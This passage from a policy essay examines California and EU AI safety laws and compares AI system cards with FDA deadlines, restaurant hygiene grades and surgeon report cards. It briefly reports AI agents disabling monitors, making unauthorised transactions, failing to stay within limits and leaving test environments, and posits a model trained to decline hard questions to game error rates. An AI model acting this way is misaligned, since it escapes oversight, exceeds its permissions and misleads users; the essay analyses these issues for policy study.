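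The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court might count violations differently, but the order to change would probably matter more than the penalties.

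The lawsuit could make developers less willing to publish. Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure about agents disabling monitors and a November research report's finding that more capable models were harder to supervise. A company that had disclosed neither would have given him less to quote. But he also accuses OpenAI of withholding information and says it has not answered detailed questions, so silence would carry legal risk too. The outcome may show developers whether disclosure or silence is riskier.

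Before the suit, California was already monitoring compliance with its laws across the industry, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta and attorneys general from both parties had also asked Congress to regulate the largest developers. A company that tightens its safeguards under these conditions may be responding more to the chance of tougher laws than to its duties under SB 53.

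### Whether the laws changed testing

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess dangerous abilities and to publish the results. It does not set a minimum number of tests or days of testing, so a developer could comply by accurately describing three days of weak testing.

The published figures do not suggest that the law lengthened testing windows. METR's window with Claude Mythos 5.1, the longest documented for an outside tester in 2026, was shorter than its window with GPT-5 in 2025 and half the standard in the EU's code. Too few developers publish these figures to establish whether the law had no effect. The code sets the most explicit standard for testing time of any of these rules, so it is the most likely to affect testing directly, especially now that the Commission can impose fines.

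The laws have had a clearer effect on what developers publish. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code. It covers reporting to outside bodies, input from external experts, and how the company may change the framework. A single document written for regulators is easier to check than promises scattered across system cards and blog posts, but it does not show that anyone ran an additional test.

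SB 53 could also end late reports like those on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, because large developers now have to publish before they deploy. Researchers could measure the delay between release and report for every major model before and after January 2026, using companies below the revenue threshold as a comparison. Smaller companies differ in many other ways, but this would still be better evidence than the dates of a few well-known releases.

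If reports do arrive earlier, it might be because developers finished their tests sooner, postponed the launch until the report was ready, or wrote a shorter report. The first two would be improvements, but the third would mean that a publication rule had led developers to publish less. A study would therefore have to compare the reports' contents as well as their timing.

### Whether binding policies get weaker

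Once a law punishes companies for misrepresenting whether they follow their own policies, vague promises become safer than specific ones, because a promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise of a month of outside testing. As a result, the most careful company may take the greatest legal risk.

OpenAI's documents fit this prediction in one respect. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework still contains internal practices that go beyond the law, while its Frontier Governance Framework turns the relevant parts into a document for regulators. It published the Frontier Governance Framework three and a half months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking the Preparedness Framework. Keeping the more ambitious promises separate could limit OpenAI's liability. But the company also needed a document that matched the headings of the European and Californian rules,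 which is enough reason to write a new one.

Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic abandoned its general promise to pause. The timing again fits the prediction, but the company attributed the change to its rivals' actions and had been loosening the promise since 2024. It had publicly supported SB 53 before the governor signed it, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Legal risk may have played a part anyway, since a company can support a law and still prefer promises that are easy to keep under it.

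The fines alone give companies little reason to promise less. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and far less for OpenAI or Anthropic. If a company thought it had a 10% chance of breaking a promise once, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. Investigations, bad publicity and demands for internal documents could cost much more, so they are a stronger reason.

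SB 53 discourages weak policies in other ways. A large developer must cover ten subjects in its framework, review the document every year and report major changes within 30 days. Rivals, journalists and customers can then see what it has removed, though they will notice a deleted deadline more easily than a commitment that was vague from the start.

The attack on Hugging Face also pushed OpenAI towards stricter rules, despite the legal risk of writing them down. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* suggested in August that the bigger test would be whether the company made its emergency safeguards permanent in the next version of its Preparedness Framework. If that version includes a 30-minute limit for resolving alerts, for instance, an outsider with access to OpenAI's records could check whether staff met it, but nobody could check a promise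 of a "rapid" response.

Courts may hold a company to a promise even if it is outside the official framework. In the November lawsuit, Bonta argues that OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive under a law that also covers ordinary advertising. If that argument succeeds, companies will have a reason to make all their public claims more accurate, either by improving their precautions or by claiming less.

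A later state law, SB 315, will require outside audits from January 2028, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it, according to Terms.Law (2026). Auditors could discover tests that a developer planned and then dropped, which readers of a system card cannot. But if auditors judge each company only against its own framework, a company that makes vague promises will pass more easily. Minimum requirements for the framework, such as a fixed testing window for outside evaluators, would remove much of that advantage.

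## Deadlines and disclosure in medicine, food and other industries

The new AI laws have been in force too briefly to show whether haste or disclosure changes how many people a product harms. Other industries have longer records, including counts of people who fell ill or died. American drug regulators have worked to deadlines since the 1990s, and some governments publish hygiene grades for restaurants and death rates for heart surgeons.

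### Drug approvals just before a deadline

A 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to finish most of its reviews by set dates. Approvals then bunched up just before the deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted how many in each group later left the market for safety reasons or had to carry a "black box" warning, the strongest the FDA requires.

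Carpenter's team first found later problems with 14% of drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the rest. The FDA objected to errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that the team had missed "four or five" black box warnings, but said that the FDA had missed many too, and put the raw data online. In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had later problems, compared with 5% of the other 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

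Those percentages work out to about 13 and 11 drugs. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, but the numbers are small enough for a few errors to matter. Four or five extra warnings would raise the rate in a group of 226 drugs from 3% to 5%.

The best objection is that the two groups of drugs may have differed from the start. Reviewers can approve a clear case early but may argue over a doubtful one until the deadline. The doubtful drugs would then have more safety problems later, with or without a deadline. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli similarly argued that a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, describes the connection between deadlines and safety as "potential",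 which seems about right.

The finding also concerns decisions made near a deadline, which is a slightly different problem from a short testing window. If the FDA has 12 months for a review, a drug approved in month 11 has had more attention than one approved in month 8, but reviewers may settle their remaining doubts too quickly near the deadline. The closest parallel in AI is a launch that goes ahead although some testers feel uneasy, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Drug companies finish their main clinical trials before the review begins, whereas a hurried AI developer may cut the experiments themselves. The FDA also has no rival, so its deadlines can't show the effects of competition.

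### Releasing software early and repairing it later

A software company can fix its product after selling it, whereas a drug company cannot fix a pill that a patient has already swallowed. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models how this affects when companies release software. Writing a fix costs roughly the same for a thousand customers as for a hundred million, so a company with a larger market has reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and to spend more on repairs afterwards. Even so, a monopolist in the model releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

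This is a theory about software firms, without data on their bugs, but it resembles OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. The argument is reasonable for an agent that makes unauthorised purchases, because the developer can refund the customer and change the agent, but it fails for a model whose weights anyone can download. AI models may also be harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often correct one line without changing the rest, but when OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra to be more persistent, the model became worse at staying within its limits.

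### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but owners did not have to show customers the results. A month after the broadcast, the county voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene inspection result in the window. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, and restaurants with lower scores had to display the number itself.

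Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, treated the new rule requiring restaurants to display hygiene grade cards as a natural experiment. They matched inspection results with confidential tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, after allowing for two changes in the scoring rules.

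Some cities in the county let restaurants decide whether to display the card, and scores there rose by 3.25 points. This roughly fits the unravelling argument, because a restaurant that hides its grade looks as if it has a bad one. But Jin and Leslie caution that the owners may instead have been preparing for compulsory display.

Higher scores can come from cleaner kitchens or from more lenient inspectors. To tell which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for illnesses that usually come from food, and found that restaurant grade cards had reduced them by 20%. This became one of the most influential results in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading afterwards. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the 20% figure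 in 61% of the debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues had believed the result and used it to plan a trial of grading in Seattle. When their calculations suggested that the trial could hardly detect a 20% effect, they went back to the Los Angeles data and extended the hospital records from five years to 26. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the period Jin and Leslie studied. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Illness then fell across the region, including in Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

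| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had spared. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had also introduced grades in 1998, they found the same apparent effect.

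Ho and colleagues also found a fault in the statistics. The original model assumed that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. After they corrected this, the effect disappeared when Los Angeles was compared with Southern California. Compared with the rest of the state, a fall of about 18% remained for the original years, but it shrank and was no longer statistically significant once they included campylobacter, the other leading cause of bacterial food poisoning.

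Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply of the same title. They agreed that the fall in Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the fall in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers 55,000 square miles and that illness had been falling since 1994. Inspectors also needed months to reach more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. In the data, the fall appeared everywhere at once, which the outbreak explains better than the grades do.

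The grades may still have prevented illness. In an earlier summary of the research, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader note that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so even a sound study might miss a substantial benefit.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, and the evidence that customers responded still stands. The higher scores are harder to interpret, because Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures as evidence that lenient marking did not explain them. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, but it is not known how much of that rise reflected better hygiene.

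### Surgeons' report cards

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, the year Pennsylvania published both. Officials adjusted the figures for how ill each patient was, since more patients will die under a surgeon who takes the worst cases. But surgeons can see things about a patient that the official data leave out, so they can improve their figures by turning away people who look likely to die as well as by operating better.

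In a made-up example, a hospital has 100 patients with mild disease and 20 with severe disease. Of the mild cases, 1% die after surgery. Of the severe cases, 10% die after surgery and 20% die without it. If the surgeons operate on everyone, three patients die, and the published death rate is 2.5%. If they refuse ten of the severe cases, two of the 110 patients they operate on die, and the published rate falls to 1.8%. But two of the ten they refused also die, so total deaths rise from three to four.

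Early studies of New York looked only at patients who had surgery, and reported dramatic improvements in care. Surgeons can affect who is in that group by choosing whom to operate on, so *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) also followed all elderly heart attack patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme, whether or not they had an operation. Surgeons cannot easily choose who has a heart attack and is counted, because it is an emergency that almost always leads to hospital. The study covered 1987 to 1994 and compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states.

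The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals. But bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients, costs went up and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. Hospitals gave some severely ill patients less effective treatments that did not count towards the report card, according to a summary by the University of Bristol. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

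The main weakness is that only two states had these report cards, so the estimated effect would include anything else that changed for heart patients in New York or Pennsylvania in the early 1990s. Dranove and colleagues also measured only the short run. Surgeons can start turning patients away immediately, but hospitals may need years to improve their surgery.

Publication itself seems to have caused both the good and the bad effects. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) draws on Dranove and colleagues and on a later study by Chen and Meinecke to conclude that report cards change quality and patient selection only when the public can see them. If AI developers behave similarly, a public ranking would prompt both more repairs and more gaming than private feedback.

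### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Unlike a hygiene grade, which shows customers how bad a problem is, many disclosures show only that there might be one, as when a doctor mentions being paid by a drug company. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this kind of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, using jars of coins. One person estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had had a better look at it. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate and others if it was high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about the second arrangement.

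Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. For example, if a jar holds $20, an adviser with a secret conflict might suggest $24, and the client might take off $1 and guess $23. With the conflict disclosed, the adviser might suggest $28, and the client might take off $3 and guess $25, which is further from the true amount even though the client was more sceptical.

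In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers studied two reasons for this. Advisers exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect, and they feel less guilty about biased advice once they have given a warning. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah discuss a further problem that may arise with a real doctor. A patient who ignores the advice after such a warning may seem to be accusing the doctor of dishonesty.

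Unlike students guessing at coins, an adviser in a hospital or bank can lose a reputation, and can often give up a conflict of interest instead of disclosing it. Some later experiments found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that it helped most where the experiment made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the point is fair, because doctors with a conflict usually believe what they say. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse. They add that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

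Robertson, a law professor, found that disclosure improves lay people's decisions when they can also consult an unbiased adviser. That result is the most useful one for AI because a developer that judges its own model safe has a conflict of interest. If the developer only admits this in a system card, readers still don't know how far to discount its judgment. They could learn that from an external evaluator's second opinion, provided that the evaluator did not depend on the developer's goodwill.

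### Conditions for effective disclosure

Restaurant grades changed what customers did, and surgeons' report cards changed which patients got surgery. Merely disclosing a conflict of interest left people worse off. These differences suggest five conditions for disclosure to work.

| Condition | Hygiene grades | Surgeons' report cards | System cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple, comparable measure | One letter | One adjusted death rate | Dozens of tests, which differ between developers |
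| Shown at the moment of choice | In the window | In a separate report, of little use in an emergency | In a separate document, sometimes late |
| Checked by someone independent | County inspectors | State agencies | Mostly the developer, with some outside tests |
| Hard to game | Surprise visits, but possibly lenient marking | Surgeons can avoid the sickest patients | The developer chooses and runs most tests |
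| A seller who loses custom | A restaurants gain 5.7% in revenue, C restaurants lose 1% | Highly rated surgeons gained patients in one study | Unknown |

The five conditions come from only a few cases, so they are closer to informed guesses than to laws. The best-known book on the subject, by Fung, Graham and Weil, used Los Angeles as its model of successful disclosure, so part of the standard advice depends on the disputed 20% figure. Each condition still makes sense on its own, and other evidence supports some of them.

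Some of the clearest evidence supports putting disclosures where people make their choices. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that after the review site Yelp started showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others, and by a further 9% when Yelp added an alert for the worst. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. The city was already inspecting these restaurants, so much of the gain came from where people saw the score. An AI company could similarly put a failure rate beside a model's name in the menu where customers choose it. The experiments on AI warnings suggest that the rate would have to be specific.

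System cards are also hard to compare. A company can read how often GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's tests, but cannot compare that with a rival's figure unless the rival ran the same scenarios. Gray Swan's tracker comes closer to a hygiene grade, because one outside firm puts every model through the same tests. But a single grade for a whole model would go too far, because a hospital and a games studio need different things from a language model. Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, raised a similar problem with health insurers in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005). He warned that their customers want different things, and that insurers might chase a good grade even where its criteria did not suit those customers.

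Independent checks can also fail. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that New York's inspectors differed so much from one another that the city's grades were unreliable. AI evaluators would need common scoring rules and occasional repeat tests by a second team, or a model's grade might depend on who tested it.

Gaming is probably the most serious danger, and it could take the same form as it did among the surgeons. Suppose a model gets 95% of 80 easy medical questions right and half of 20 hard ones, so 14 of its 100 answers are wrong. If its developer trains it to decline all the hard questions, only 4 of 80 answers are wrong, and the published error rate falls from 14% to 5%. Declining may be wise when a wrong answer could kill someone, but it can also leave people with difficult questions worse off. The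 remedy is to count everyone who needed help, including those who got none, as Dranove and colleagues did. For a model, that means publishing how often it declined to answer and what happened to the users it turned away.

Nobody has measured whether a bad result in a system card loses a developer customers. Even when customers respond to published results, the effect can be small. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which report cards led patients to choose better nursing homes, but only to a "minimal" extent.

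### Where the comparison breaks down

Los Angeles inspected each restaurant about twice a year, and a kitchen that is clean in March will often still be clean in June. A major AI model may have a successor within ten weeks, and its developer can change its instructions or filters before then. Frequent changes make any grade less useful. In another study that Ho and colleagues summarise, school grades affected house prices at first, but the effect faded because the grades fluctuated partly by chance. A grade for an AI model would need a date and a version number, and would have to expire after a substantial change.

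Diners choose their restaurant, but someone whose bank loses money to an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model involved, and so could not have avoided the harm by reading its card. The salmonella outbreak is a better parallel than the hygiene grades, because the contamination came from a supplier and a restaurant's A grade did not show whether its eggs were safe. Five counties jointly warned the public about raw eggs, and egg producers began testing for salmonella, vaccinating hens and following stricter safety rules. Ho and colleagues think the producers' measures probably did much to reduce illness, though nobody has separated their effect from that of the warning. Many companies build products on the same few AI models, so a fault at the developer can spread in a similar way, and the developer is best placed to remove it.

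The worst harms from AI are also too rare for researchers to tell quickly whether disclosure reduces them. California's hospitals recorded 910 admissions for food-borne illness in 1999 by Jin and Leslie's definition, and researchers still disagree about whether a policy reduced them by a fifth. If one major AI release in 1,000 led to a catastrophe and disclosure halved that risk, 100 major releases a year would lead to an average of one catastrophe every 20 years instead of one every ten. Researchers would need many decades to notice the difference. They would have to study more common events instead, such as agents leaving their test environments or safeguards failing under attack. Those events are useful measures only if they rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe and developers report them consistently.
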